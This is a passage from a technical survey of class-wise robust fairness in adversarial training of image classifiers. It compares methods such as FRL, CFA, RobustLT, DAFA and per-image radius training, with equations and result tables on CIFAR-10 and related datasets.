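In real training, boundary errors fall as the radii grow, which slows the growth. But under the printed rule, a radius keeps growing until it reaches the cap of 16/255 or the boundary error of its class drops to 5%, and the finished Remargin network still had an average boundary error of 35.0%. Given enough updates, all classes would reach the cap and have equal budgets again. The rule would then amount to training with a larger shared radius, which Ma and colleagues found to widen the gap between classes.

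It isn't clear which version produced the published results. Xu and colleagues write that Remargin enlarges the radius "for some classes", which fits the relative version. But average boundary error on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.9% to 35.0%, which is easier to explain if most radii grew.

### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues measured the following errors under a PGD attack of radius 8/255. The networks are again ResNet-18s, and the tolerance is 5%. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. The worst class can differ between columns.

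| Dataset and method | Average clean error | Worst clean error | Worst boundary error | Average robust error | Worst robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES ($\beta=6$) | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Reweight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Remargin | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
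| CIFAR-10, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 9.4% | 19.8% | 53.9% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, Reweight | 7.9% | 13.3% | 56.4% | 46.1% | 69.7% |
| SVHN, Remargin | 9.2% | 17.4% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 67.0% |
| SVHN, both | 7.7% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

Accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class rose from 17.3% with PGD training to 24.5% with Remargin and 30.5% with both variants together. This lowered average clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On SVHN, average clean error didn't rise.

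Remargin reduced boundary error, while Reweight barely changed it on CIFAR-10 and increased it on SVHN. The results for worst-class robust error are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, Reweight alone had a lower error than Remargin alone (73.3% against 75.5%), though at a tolerance of 7% the two were practically tied. Remargin had the lower error on SVHN, and its lead was large on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, where worst-class robust error was 78.8% for PGD training, 76.8% for Reweight, 70.5% for Remargin and 67.1% for the two combined. In all of these comparisons, the combination had a lower worst-class robust error than either method alone.

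However, the Remargin rows probably don't isolate the effect of the radius. Worst clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.8% to 24.9%, and larger perturbations are unlikely to have caused such a large improvement. A better explanation is that Remargin replaces only the boundary weights of FRL and keeps the extra weight on clean errors. The description of the algorithm is ambiguous on this point. According to it, the radius update replaces step 7, but in the printed listing step 7 adjusts the clean weights and step 8 adjusts the boundary weights.

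The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. FRL uses the TRADES penalty, and TRADES with $\beta=6$ already brings worst-class robust error down to 77.6%. Compared with TRADES, the full method lowers worst-class robust error by 8 points instead of 13, and its average robust error is 3.4 points higher.

Wei and colleagues later tested the full FRL method, with both variants, on CIFAR-10 under the stronger AutoAttack. They reported robust accuracy averaged over five runs, with and without a running average of the network's weights.

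| Method | Best checkpoint, average / worst class | Last checkpoint, average / worst class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 48.3% / 21.7% | 46.9% / 18.5% |
| TRADES, averaged weights | 49.7% / 24.2% | 48.3% / 20.7% |
| FRL | 45.9% / 25.4% | 44.7% / 23.1% |
| FRL, averaged weights | 46.1% / 25.6% | 44.9% / 24.5% |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.1% / 26.5% | 49.3% / 21.5% |

The worst class still gains under a stronger attack, but the gain is smaller and the average falls further. When both FRL and the baseline use averaged weights, FRL improves the worst class by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and lowers the average by 3.6. CFA does better on both measures at that checkpoint, although its lead over plain FRL on the worst class is 1.1 points and FRL's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.0. At the last checkpoint, FRL protects the worst class better than CFA by 1.6 points,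 or 3.0 with averaged weights. Wei and colleagues attribute FRL's gains mainly to reduced overfitting.

In the comparison, FRL's worst-class clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was 71.4%, against 67.8% for TRADES and 66.2% for TRADES with CFA. This is awkward for CFA's central argument that strong attacks mainly damage the clean accuracy of hard classes, because FRL uses large radii on those classes. The result shows that a trainer can combine large radii with good clean accuracy on the hardest class. It doesn't show that large radii are harmless, because FRL also puts extra weight on clean errors.

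An independent reproduction, *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, found less support for larger radii. It tested both variants with a much smaller network and dataset, chosen to fit into about ten hours on a free computing service. Reweighting narrowed the gaps between classes in both clean and robust error, as in the original. Enlarging the radius of poorly performing classes also narrowed the gaps but did not make the worst classes more robust, which suggests that the gaps closed because other classes got worse. The small scale and limited tuning make this weak evidence against the CIFAR-10 results, but it is a reason not to judge a method by the gap alone.

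### Larger budgets for rare classes

Unlike CIFAR-10, real datasets are often long-tailed, with many examples of a few classes and few of the rest. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a larger training radius for the rarer class in this setting.

The setting has two classes whose points are normally distributed with equal spread $\sigma$, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The classes differ only in that one is $K$ times as common as the other, so neither is intrinsically harder. Only some features are strong enough to keep their sign, on average, under the test attack. The classifier is linear, with non-negative weights $w$ and an adjustable offset that moves the boundary towards one class or the other.

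Training minimizes the average error over all examples, and most of those belong to the common class. With equal radii, the best boundary for this average lies closer to the rare class, which therefore has more errors, both clean and under attack. Unequal radii can undo the shift. Let $\|w\|_1$ be the sum of the weights and $A$ the weighted average distance of a class centre from zero per feature. A training attack of radius $\epsilon_y$ reduces that distance to $A-\epsilon_y$ for class $y$. The best boundary then lies exactly midway between the two centres if

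$$(A-\epsilon_{\text{common}})^2 - (A-\epsilon_{\text{rare}})^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln K}{\|w\|_1^2}$$

For $K>1$ the right-hand side is positive, so the rare class needs the larger radius. The attack moves the rare class's few training points so close to the boundary that shifting the boundary further towards them would cause as many errors in the rare class as it would prevent in the common class.

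From this condition, Zhang, Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the difference between the radii:

$$\epsilon_{\text{rare}} - \epsilon_{\text{common}} \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\|w\|_1}\sqrt{\ln K}$$

The paper then treats the difference itself as proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, which is a stronger claim than the limit supports. With $A=2$, $\sigma=\|w\|_1=1$ and a radius of 0.2 for the common class, the rare class needs a radius 0.44 larger when $K=2$ and 1.12 larger when $K=4$. The difference grows by a factor of 2.5, while $\sqrt{\log K}$ grows by a factor of 1.4. Above $K\approx5$, no radius for the rare class balances the two classes in this example. The paper concedes that the $\sqrt{\log K}$ form depends on its simplified setting, and that the main lesson is that rarer classes need larger radii.

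For more than two classes, they define $K_y$ as the number of examples in the most common class divided by the number in class $y$. With $P(y)$ for the share of training examples in class $y$, the radius is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon + \gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how unequal the budgets are. The average budget over all training images stays at $\epsilon$, unlike in CFA or Remargin.

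In the RobustLT experiments, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has an imbalance ratio of 50. If the classes keep their usual order, the number of images falls in steps from 5,000 airplanes to 100 trucks. With the chosen settings of $\gamma=0.3$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, the formula gives radii of 5.6/255 for airplane, 8.0/255 for automobile, 9.8/255 for cat and 12.9/255 for truck. The full RobustLT method also raises all radii gradually from zero over the first 80% of training on this dataset.

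Of the several training methods tested with RobustLT, the strongest was AT-BSL, which combines adversarial training with a loss that corrects for class frequencies. On a large network (WRN-28-10), adding RobustLT to AT-BSL raised average robust accuracy under PGD from 38.0% to 42.1%, and the average over the eight rarest classes from 28.6% to 36.0%. Adding CFA or DAFA instead raised the average for those eight classes to about 30.3%. With RobustLT, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.6% to 37.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

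The benefit depends heavily on the network. With a ResNet-18, RobustLT raised accuracy on the eight rarest classes only from 31.5% to 32.5%. The gradual increase in radius also accounts for part of the gains. Zhang, Guo and colleagues varied this increase separately from the differences between class budgets. Larger differences improved robust accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, and they did not always improve clean accuracy. An average over eight of ten classes is also a poor measure of accuracy on the worst class.

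These results don't carry over directly to hard classes in balanced data. On ordinary CIFAR-10, $K=1$ for every pair of classes and the balancing condition gives equal radii, even for cat and truck. In the long-tailed version, truck gets the largest budget, although it is one of the easier classes in ordinary CIFAR-10.

A larger budget also affects average error differently for rare and hard classes. For a rare class, it corrects a distortion in the training data. If the test set has equally many images per class, moving the boundary back to the middle in the model lowers both the average test error and the rare class's error. Balanced data has no such distortion, even if one class is harder. When the training and test radii are equal and a linear classifier minimizes average robust error, a larger budget for the hard class can lower that class's error only by raising the easy class's error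 by at least as much.

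## The case for setting budgets by how close classes are to each other

A larger budget for one class usually lowers accuracy on another, so a trainer who wants to protect the hard classes also has to decide which classes will lose accuracy. CFA and Remargin do not address this choice. They set each class's budget from that class's own errors, without regard to which other classes the network confuses it with. Lee and colleagues argue that most of the lost accuracy should come from the classes that resemble the hard one. Their method, Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training (DAFA), compares the classes two at a time. In each pair it moves some budget and loss weight from the easier class to the harder one, and more if the network often mistakes the harder class for the easier one.

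### Where the errors on cats go

When an attack succeeds on a picture of a cat, the network usually classifies it as another animal. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives the full counts of predicted classes for the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. The network was trained with TRADES and attacked with a slightly strengthened version of PGD.

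| Network's answer | Unmodified images | Images under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Any of the four vehicles | 42 | 97 |

Of the 738 cat images misclassified under attack, 87% are classified as other animals, and about a third as dogs. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 56% would be animals. Only 30 of the errors are automobiles or ships, which are two of the easiest classes. A method that weakens training on automobiles to help cats therefore targets a confusion that is rare.

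Tian and colleagues found the same grouping on six datasets. The confusion is roughly symmetric, so if attacks often make a network mistake cats for dogs, they also often make it mistake dogs for cats. They rarely make it confuse animals with vehicles. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, report a similar pattern for another network. They also plotted the internal features of a network trained without attacks, and cats already lay close to dogs, birds and deer, though they point out that a two-dimensional plot distorts distances. The resemblance thus seems to exist before adversarial training, which then makes it matter more.

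Besides counting errors, Tian and colleagues ran two experiments to test how dogs affect robustness on cats. In the first, they removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the model. Of 200 cats that the attack had previously made the model classify as dogs, 119 became robust. The model still misclassified the other 81 under attack, but as something else. In the second, they kept the dogs but lowered the TRADES weight $\beta$ for dogs from 6 to 0.5, leaving it at 6 for every other class, including cats. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. This is good evidence that a hard class can gain at its neighbour's expense, but the experiment changed $\beta$ rather than the radius.

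### Difficulty depends on the other classes

Lee and colleagues trained two networks with TRADES, each on five CIFAR-10 classes. One distinguished cats from horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other distinguished the same cats from airplanes, ships, trucks and automobiles. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first task and the highest in the second. The difficulty of classifying cats robustly therefore depends on the other classes in the task.

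This doesn't quite show that resemblance is the only cause. In the first task, each class had to be distinguished from four other animals, and cat still came last. Cats may resemble the other animals more than those animals resemble each other, or they may also be more varied.

To separate these explanations, they compared distance and variance across all ten classes. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, just before it computes the class scores. A class's centre is the average of its images' features. Distance here means the average distance from a class's centre to the other nine centres, and variance means the average squared distance of a class's images from their own centre. Robust accuracy clearly tracked distance but showed no visible relation to variance.

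The second finding counts against the models of Ma and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, in which a class is hard because its points are more widely spread. But the comparison covers only ten classes, and the distances come from the same adversarially trained network whose accuracy they are supposed to explain. A network that can't tell cats from dogs will tend to place their centres close together, so the correlation would appear even if the difficulty had some other source. Spread in a network's features is also not the same as spread in the images.

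Image backgrounds also affect how close classes are to each other. When Tian and colleagues put coloured backgrounds behind handwritten digits, which digits the network confused under attack depended on the backgrounds rather than the digits' shapes. On CIFAR-10, replacing the backgrounds of the test cats with plain white raised their robust accuracy from 26.2% to 40.3% and reduced the number misclassified as dogs under attack from 254 to 136. The closeness of cats and dogs in an adversarially trained network therefore depends only partly on what the animals look like.

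### Two classes moving apart

The theory behind DAFA uses two equally common, normally distributed classes and a linear classifier. In each of $d$ dimensions, the hard class has its centre at $\eta$ and standard deviation $\sigma > 1$. The easy class has its centre at $-\alpha\eta$, with $\alpha \ge 1$, and standard deviation 1. Raising $\alpha$ moves the classes apart. If the training and test attacks both have radius $\epsilon < \eta$, the best classifier has this robust error on the hard class:

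$$\Phi\!\left(-A g + \sqrt{\frac{A^2 g^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}}\,\right), \qquad A = \frac{2\sqrt d\,\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}, \qquad g = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta - \epsilon$$

The quantity $g$ is half the distance between the centres in each dimension, minus the attack radius $\epsilon$, so an attack has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the clean error of a classifier trained without attacks.

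As $\alpha$ grows, the hard class's error falls, with or without an attack (Theorem 1), and the gap between the two classes' errors shrinks (Theorem 2). A corollary is that switching from ordinary to adversarial training widens this gap more when the classes are close, provided that they are already well separated relative to their spread.

The one-dimensional example from the discussion of shared and separate radii, which has $\eta=2$, a standard deviation of 2 for the hard class, and both radii equal to 0.2, illustrates this. With the centres 4 apart, the hard class's robust error is 15.4%, 9.4 points above the easy class's. With the centres 6 apart, the hard class's error falls to 4.0% and the gap to 2.3 points. Training and testing without attacks gives gaps of 7.3 and 1.6 points, so the attack adds about two points to the gap for the close pair and less than one for the distant pair.

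In both theorems, though, the gap comes from the unequal spread. If $\sigma$ were 1, both classes would have the same error at every distance, because the distance between them is the same for both. Closeness only magnifies the gap that unequal spread creates, which fits poorly with the finding that variance doesn't predict accuracy. With ten classes, distance could produce a gap on its own, because one class can have more near neighbours than another. I think this is the better argument for DAFA, but the theorems don't cover it.

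Lee and colleagues tested the two-class prediction by training each network to tell birds from one other class, either deer, horse or truck (in order of increasing distance from bird). The further the other class was from bird, the more accurate the network was on birds and the smaller the accuracy gap between the two classes. They chose deer, horse and truck because networks are about equally accurate on these classes when they are paired with one another, which suggests that the three are similarly difficult in themselves.

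### How unequal budgets move a boundary

For the effect of separate radii, the model becomes simpler. Both classes now have the same spread, with centres at $\eta$ and $-\eta$, and train with radii $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ below $\eta$. The training attack moves the centres to $\eta-\epsilon_+$ and $-\eta+\epsilon_-$. The best boundary lies midway between the shifted centres, at

$$\frac{\epsilon_- - \epsilon_+}{2}$$

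If the positive class has the larger budget, this is below zero, so the boundary is closer to the negative class. The positive class then has a lower clean error than it would after ordinary training, and the negative class has a higher one. This is Theorem 3. (The sentence that introduces the theorem has the two classes the wrong way round, but its inequality and its proof both give the result stated here.)

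As an example, take one dimension with centres at 1 and −1, standard deviation 1 and a test radius of 0.3 for both classes.

| Budget, positive class | Budget, negative class | Boundary | Robust error, positive class | Robust error, negative class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 18.4% | 30.9% |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 18.4% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 18.4% | 30.9% |

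With equal budgets, each centre is 1 away from the boundary. The test attack reduces that distance by 0.3, leaving 0.7. A normally distributed point falls more than 0.7 standard deviations below its centre 24.2% of the time. Budgets of 0.5 and 0.1 move the boundary by 0.2, so after the attack the positive class has 0.9 left and the negative class has 0.5.

The last three rows have the same errors because only the difference between the budgets matters in this model. A trainer can favour a class equally well by raising its budget or by cutting its neighbour's by the same amount. The negative class does worse with a budget of 0.5 in the last row than with 0.3 in the first because its neighbour's budget grew by more. The exact equivalence between raising one budget and cutting the other requires the classes to be equally spread, so it fails in the earlier example, where one class was more widely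 spread.

The shift raises average robust error slightly, from 24.2% to 24.6%. It also raises the worst-class error, because the classes started with equal error. Unequal budgets help the worst class only if the class with the larger budget started with higher error.

An experiment on real images agrees with the direction of the shift. Lee and colleagues trained three networks to tell birds from cats, using TRADES and different pairs of budgets, and attacked all of them at 6/255. With equal budgets, the accuracies on the two classes were similar. With unequal ones, the class with the larger budget did better both on clean images and under attack. (With PGD training on all ten classes, in contrast, DAFA's budgets used alone lower worst-class robust accuracy.)

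That leaves the question of which neighbour should pay. Lee and colleagues illustrate their answer with three equally wide bell curves on a line, the hard class A lying between a near class B and a far class C. With numbers that are not from the paper, put A at 0, B at 2 and C at −3, all with standard deviation 1 and boundaries midway between neighbours. A's clean error is 22.5%. To reduce it by 3 points, a trainer can do one of two things:

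- Move the boundary with B by 0.13, which raises B's error by 3.4 points.
- Move the boundary with C by 0.29, which raises C's error by 4.6 points.

Taking from B, the near class, is better for average accuracy because more of A's points lie close to that boundary. But B's error rises from 15.9% to 19.3%, almost the same as A's new error of 19.5%, so taking much more from B would make B the worst class. C starts with an error of 6.7%, so its error can rise further before it becomes the worst class. Someone who cared only about the worst class would eventually have to take from C too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class may change.

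### The weight formula

DAFA measures closeness by the network's own uncertainty. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ when it sees attacked training images of class $i$. A low $p_i(i)$ means that class $i$ is hard, and a high $p_i(j)$ means that the network tends to see class $i$ as class $j$. Every class starts with weight 1. For each pair in which $i$ is the harder class, so that $p_i(i) < p_j(j)$, DAFA takes

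$$\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

from the weight of $j$ and adds it to the weight of $i$. Over all pairs, the weight of class $i$ is

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} \Big[ \mathbf 1\{p_i(i) < p_j(j)\}\, p_i(j)\,p_j(j) \;-\; \mathbf 1\{p_i(i) > p_j(j)\}\, p_j(i)\,p_i(i) \Big]$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall size of the transfers. The factor $p_j(j)$ came from experience: when several neighbours were equally close to a hard class, taking more from the easier ones worked better.

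Here is an example with three classes and made-up probabilities.

| True class | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ship | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With $\lambda=1$, dog gives cat $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Ship gives cat $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and gives dog the same amount. The weights are therefore

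$$W_{\text{cat}} = 1 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 1.33, \quad W_{\text{dog}} = 1 - 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.85, \quad W_{\text{ship}} = 1 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 0.82$$

Multiplying by 8/255 gives the training budgets. The last column of the next table shows what CFA's rule would give with $\lambda_1=0.5$ if each class's accuracy under the training attack equalled its diagonal probability above.

| Class | DAFA weight | DAFA budget | CFA budget |
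| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1.33 | 10.6/255 | 8.0/255 |
| Dog | 0.85 | 6.8/255 | 8.8/255 |
| Ship | 0.82 | 6.6/255 | 11.2/255 |

The two methods rank the classes in opposite order. Because dog resembles cat, DAFA gives it nearly the same budget as ship, even though dog is a much harder class. A rule that only enlarged the budgets of hard classes would have given dog a budget between those of cat and ship, and well above ship's.

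Any increase in one class's weight is offset by decreases in others, so the weights add up to the number of classes, here 3. If the classes are equally large, the average budget stays at 8/255. This makes comparisons with ordinary TRADES cleaner than for CFA or Remargin, which can change the average attack strength.

DAFA's formula computes transfers between pairs of classes, but each class still has a single budget. In the example, cat's budget exceeds dog's by 3.8/255 and ship's by 4.1/255. If differences in budget move boundaries, as in the two-class model, DAFA pushes the boundary between cat and ship at least as hard as the one between cat and dog. This probably does little harm to ship, which has few images near that boundary, but it means the trade is less confined to similar classes than the method's motivation suggests.

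The exact measure of closeness matters little. When Lee and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the similarity of the classes' average features, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.5% to 29.6%. When they measured each pair by how often the network mistakes the easier class for the harder one, instead of the reverse, accuracy was 30.2%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

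### Training with the weights

DAFA puts the weight of each class into the TRADES loss in two places. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

$$W_y\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le W_y \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

A hard class thus gets a larger budget and more weight on classifying its clean images correctly. Lee and colleagues left the weight out of the penalty because their experiments supported Wei and colleagues' case against a large $\beta$ for hard classes.

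As a side effect, the penalty's weight relative to the clean loss also varies by class, and equals $\beta/W_y$. With $\beta=6$, this weight is 4.5 for cat, 7.1 for dog and 7.3 for ship in the example. DAFA therefore regularizes hard classes less than easy ones relative to their clean loss, as CFA does, even though the two methods adjust the radii in opposite directions.

Training on CIFAR-10 takes 110 epochs and has three stages:

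1. For the first 70 epochs, the warm-up, train with ordinary TRADES and a budget of 8/255 for every class, recording the network's outputs on the attacked images.
2. Average these outputs by class and compute all the weights once.
3. Train for the remaining 40 epochs with the weighted loss, keeping the weights fixed.

The training loop already produces the outputs, so using them adds little computation. The warm-up allows time to find out which classes the network tends to confuse, but its length isn't critical. Worst-class robust accuracy was between 30.5% and 30.6% for warm-ups of 50, 70 and 90 epochs, and between 29.3% and 29.6% for 10 and 30. Even the 90-epoch warm-up, which leaves only 20 epochs with unequal weights, gave the full improvement. Those 20 epochs include both learning-rate drops, when accuracy usually changes quickly.

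Because the weights are fixed, DAFA lacks CFA's feedback loop. If cat overtakes dog at epoch 80, dog goes on paying.

The formula can produce a negative weight. If the network assigned nearly every attacked image of the other nine classes to one very easy class, that class's weight would fall by up to 9, to near −8. A negative radius has no meaning, so DAFA clips any weight below a small positive constant. A weight also can't exceed $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, this limits a budget to 16/255, the same as Remargin's cap. In the experiments the weights stayed around 1, so the clipping was only a safeguard. If it took effect, the weights would no longer add up to the number of classes.

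A more practical worry is that the weights come from training images. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that an adversarially trained network's worst class on the training set can differ from its worst class on the test set. Two methods that reweight classes, including FRL, increased the mismatch. They didn't examine DAFA, but it also uses training images to decide which class in a pair is harder, and therefore which way to transfer weight. If two classes are similarly difficult, DAFA could take weight from the one that turns out to be weaker on new images.

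### Results on three datasets

Lee and colleagues evaluated DAFA using the A3 attack at a test radius of 8/255. All the networks are ResNet-18s. The figures are averages over the last five epochs of three runs, so they don't depend on a single unusually good checkpoint. STL-10 has ten classes of larger photographs but only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
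| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.04% / 65.70% | 49.80% / 21.31% |
| CIFAR-10, DAFA | 81.63% / 67.90% | 49.05% / 30.53% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.34% / 16.80% | 25.60% / 1.33% |
| CIFAR-100, DAFA | 58.07% / 18.67% | 25.08% / 2.33% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 61.13% / 39.29% | 31.36% / 7.73% |
| STL-10, DAFA | 60.50% / 42.23% | 29.98% / 10.73% |

With loss weights and budgets combined, the worst class on CIFAR-10 gained 9.2 points and the average fell by less than one. The budgets account for the smaller part of the gain. With a larger network, WRN-28, the worst class gained 8.0 points, from 26.2% to 34.2%, and the average fell by one point. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was one more test image out of 100, which is about as large as the variation between runs. On STL-10 the worst class gained 3 points and the average fell by 1.4.

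In the same tests on CIFAR-10, FRL reached 44.7% average and 25.8% worst-class robust accuracy, and CFA reached 50.8% and 27.6%. CFA's higher average comes partly from averaging the network's weights during training. When Lee and colleagues added ordinary weight averaging to DAFA and trained it on CFA's schedule, DAFA reached 50.6% on average and about 30% on the worst class. On STL-10, FRL and CFA each changed worst-class robust accuracy by less than a point.

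Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gain from DAFA. In their AutoAttack comparison, it reached 29.0% on the worst CIFAR-10 class, against 25.9% for TRADES, with almost the same average. That is a gain of 3.1 points, compared with 9.2 in the original study. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. Their TRADES network did 4.6 points better on its worst class than the one in the original study, while their DAFA network did 1.5 points worse. For each method, they picked the checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, which can help an ordinary TRADES network considerably because worst-class accuracy fluctuates so much.

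Zhao and colleagues also tested DAFA on MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones. On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised its worst-class robust accuracy from 22.1% to 28.0%. On CIFAR-100, however, DAFA lowered robust accuracy on the hardest tenth of the classes from 3.2% to 2.3%, and the average from 24.4% to 21.8%. Both figures had improved with a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, so with 100 classes and 500 training images in each, DAFA's benefit seems to depend on the network.

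Information about which classes a network confuses can also help without changing the budgets. Jin and colleagues record the confusions under attack in a matrix with one column per true class, so each column sums to that class's robust error. They add a penalty on the matrix's largest singular value, which focuses training on the confusions that contribute most to that value. With a network much like a ResNet-18 and the same radius for every class, this gave 49.7% average and 34.9% worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 49.1% and 20.7% for TRADES. The result supports the idea that resemblance between classes matters, but it weakens the case that training must account for it through the radius.

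### The effect of λ

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much is shifted from the easier classes to the harder ones. Lee and colleagues used 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on the other two datasets, where the hard classes start from a much lower level. They also tried a range of values on CIFAR-10. The first row, $\lambda=0$, is ordinary TRADES.

| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
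| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.0% / 65.7% | 49.8% / 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% / 69.1% | 49.5% / 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 81.6% / 67.9% | 49.1% / 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% / 64.5% | 48.4% / 32.0% |
| 2.0 | 79.8% / 62.2% | 47.4% / 29.3% |

Average clean and robust accuracy both fall steadily from $\lambda=0.5$ onwards. Worst-class clean accuracy is highest at 0.5. Worst-class robust accuracy is highest at 1.5, but worst-class clean accuracy is then lower than with ordinary TRADES. Increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 raises worst-class robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers worst-class clean accuracy by 3.4 points. This looks like a poor tradeoff, particularly as the robust figures vary by about a point between models.

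At $\lambda=2$ all four figures are lower than at 1.5. The three-class example suggests a reason. Doubling $\lambda$ there gives cat a budget of 13.3/255, leaves dog with 5.6/255, and makes cat's weight in the clean loss more than twice dog's. As transfers grow, the neighbour that gives up budget eventually becomes the worst class, and larger transfers then reduce the lowest accuracy instead of raising it. This is a guess, because the published table gives the lowest accuracy without identifying the class.

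The improvement is less sensitive to $\beta$, as long as $\beta$ is not too small. With $\lambda$ at its usual value, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy by 4.6 points at $\beta=1$, 6.3 at $\beta=3$, 9.2 at $\beta=6$ and 8.9 at $\beta=9$. Average robust accuracy fell by one point or less in each case.

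## The case for setting attack strength by image or by type of attack

CFA, Remargin and DAFA differ in which classes get the larger budgets, but all three give every image in a class the same budget. But images within a class differ a lot. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, a plain white background alone raised robust accuracy on cats by 14 points. Some methods therefore set attack strength separately for each image. Others change the kind of attack, with or without changing the radius.

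### A radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that no network can fully succeed at a shared radius of 8/255, because the balls around some images of different classes overlap. In one of their examples, the ball around a CIFAR-10 bird contains images of deer. A network that labelled every image in that ball "bird" would misclassify any real deer inside it. Other images keep an obvious class under much larger changes, so 8/255 is needlessly small for them.

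Their method stores a radius $\epsilon_i$ for every training image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image at a slightly larger radius, $\epsilon_i + \gamma$. If the network still classifies it correctly, the candidate radius is $\epsilon_i+\gamma$.
2. Otherwise attack it at $\epsilon_i$. If the network withstands this attack, the candidate is $\epsilon_i$, and if not, it is $\epsilon_i - \gamma$.
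3. Move the stored radius part of the way from its old value towards the candidate, which smooths out sudden changes.

For about the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, all images share one radius. Individual radii would collapse this early, because a new network guesses at random and nearly every attack would succeed. When the network misclassifies an image before any attack, it trains on the unmodified version instead.

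The rule doesn't take class into account, but it should still favour small radii for hard classes, because the model misclassifies more of their images under attack. It also leaves many of their images unperturbed. On average, then, it adjusts attack strength in the same direction as CFA.

Balaji and colleagues compared this with training at a fixed radius. The robust accuracies below are for a PGD attack with 1,000 steps. The fixed training radius and the test radius were both 8/255, except on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where both were 16/255.

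| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, fixed / per-image radius | Robust accuracy, fixed / per-image radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% / 87.3% | 42.4% / 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.9% / 91.3% | 44.8% / 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% / 63.9% | 19.9% / 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.0% / 62.7% | 35.8% / 22.7% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points. Robustness fell little or not at all on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it fell by 13 points at the full test radius. Against weaker ImageNet attacks, of 4/255 and 8/255, the per-image network was the more robust of the two. These figures are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether the hardest class gained or lost.

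### Stopping the attack early

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) presents friendly adversarial training (FAT), which keeps the shared radius as an upper limit but often uses much smaller perturbations. FAT runs PGD on a training image only until the network misclassifies it. Further steps would push the image far into another class's region, where attacked images of different classes mix and are hard to learn from. As training proceeds, FAT uses stronger attacks with more steps. The stated aim is better clean accuracy at competitive robustness, and stopping early also saves computation.

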